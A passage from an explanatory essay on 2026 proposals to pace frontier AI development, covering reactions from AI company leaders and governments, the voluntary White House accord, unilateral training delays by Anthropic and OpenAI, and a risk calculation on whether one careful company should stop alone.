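3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei expected some parts of the second step to be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The first step provides verification, which might be enough in the first game. In the second game, the agreements in the other two steps would also need penalties.

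Several rivals quickly agreed with him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit to any policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

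Altman went further a few days later, in a statement reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said companies need not wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before acting. He also said OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work would be safe, before any training run it expected to make a model much more capable.

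If these leaders mean what they say, none of them can as easily claim that the others will race regardless. But OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release advanced models that autumn, according to a Washington Post report cited in ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The releases did not break a promise, because both Amodei and Altman had said that pacing does not mean stopping. However, outsiders can learn little from a promise to slow down when nobody has said how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

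### How governments replied

Trump rejected the idea within a day. On 13 September he said the warnings were exaggerated and that he wanted America to stay ahead of China. On the 14th he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake the United States.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to slow down if their unreleased models were really so frightening, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said they also had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face huge damages claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

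A company can slow down without permission, as Sacks said. The main difficulty is that a company that holds back alone does worst in both games, and its rivals can still endanger the public. The damages Sacks mentioned may help, because if companies have to pay for the harm they cause, they gain less from racing. That could turn the second game into the first. Amodei wants to keep this liability but does not think it is enough on its own.

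Chinese state media were hostile too. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Amodei's support for tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China gave critics some grounds for that charge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he did not want a slowdown to let China overtake America and its allies.

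China Daily objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also quotes the newspaper's call for China and America to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. The objection has some merit. Export controls may reduce what China can gain by racing, but they also give its leaders a reason to doubt that America wants a fair agreement. Still, American officials can hardly be expected to give up this advantage before anyone knows how to check that China is complying.

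In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto concluded from these replies that a slowdown would not happen, because the companies wanted one and the governments did not. Both governments later shifted their positions slightly. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put independent board members in charge of the process.

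They committed to these measures whether or not the law required them, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of the four measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. The auditors could provide some of the verification that would help in the first game, but the measures include none of the penalties needed in the second. At the signing, Trump still described the competition as having a winner, a loser and probably no second place.

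### What Anthropic and OpenAI did alone

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

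Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It is small compared with how much the company has sped up. The nonprofit METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Even if all improvement had stopped for the six weeks, a company working at twice its old speed would make this much progress in a year, compared with the year before:

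2 × 46/52 = 1.8

Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the abilities of later ones. In the same essay, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference of at least 46 days roughly indicates how much more restraint Anthropic thinks the industry needs than Anthropic has so far accepted alone.

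Anthropic has found it hard to keep its promise to let evaluators in. METR began to assess the company under an agreement in October. Mowshowitz praises the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI, but says neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Access matters because rivals will rely on such evaluators to find out whether a company is really holding back.

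OpenAI published its own essay on the same day as Amodei's. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also promised to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But it complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

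OpenAI wants companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code.

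Amodei instead wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release. OpenAI's plan could work if companies mainly need reassurance that the others will hold back. If each would rather race even when the others hold back, Amodei's law is better because it gives someone the power to stop them.

These unilateral steps show that companies can hold back a little without an agreement, and doing so may hurt them less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors might react very differently to a year's delay.

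### Would it be better to stop alone?

Amodei does not think Anthropic should stop altogether, but he says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He therefore accepts that the race argument has a limit. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe AI is possible or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country and company took part.

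One argument for stopping alone is that a leading company speeds up the others, as Amodei admits. If so, its departure should slow them down, and those still building might take more care with nobody close behind. Giving up a valuable business would also be a warning that critics could not easily dismiss as marketing. Some rivals may also be racing only because they expect Anthropic to race.

Joe Carlsmith argues that a unilateral stop fails when some rivals will race regardless. Suppose a careful company has two rivals, and each rival has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if left to itself. The careful company has a 4% chance of causing one, and its example and research cut each rival's chance to 7%. If all three build AI, the overall risk is:

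1 − (0.96 × 0.93 × 0.93) = 17%

If the careful company stops and neither rival follows, the risk rises to 19%, because each rival's risk goes back to 10%. Carlsmith is right about this case. But if one rival follows, the risk falls to 10%. If the company cares only about the risk, it should therefore stop when the chance that one rival will follow is above about 23%.

The result also depends on the third step of the race argument. If the careful company had no effect on its rivals, the risk with all three building would be about 22%, and the company would reduce it to 19% by stopping, even if neither rival followed. To justify taking part, the company has to reduce the risk from its rivals by more than the risk it adds, even if it is the safest of the three. Nobody outside the company has measured whether Anthropic does this.

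A company could avoid going first by promising to hold back for as long as particular rivals do, and letting inspectors confirm that it is holding back. A rival that believes this promise can no longer expect to race alone for long. Its choice is then mainly between both holding back, worth 4 to it, and both racing, worth 1, so the promise can help even in the second game. The promise will not work if a rival could build a decisive lead before anyone noticed, or if the rival does not care what others do.

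Even if a company would make the world more dangerous by stopping while others continued, it still has to justify carrying on to the people it puts at risk. They might ask it to continue if stopping would raise their risk from 17% to 19%. But they would need to trust those figures, which currently come mostly from companies that profit if they keep building.
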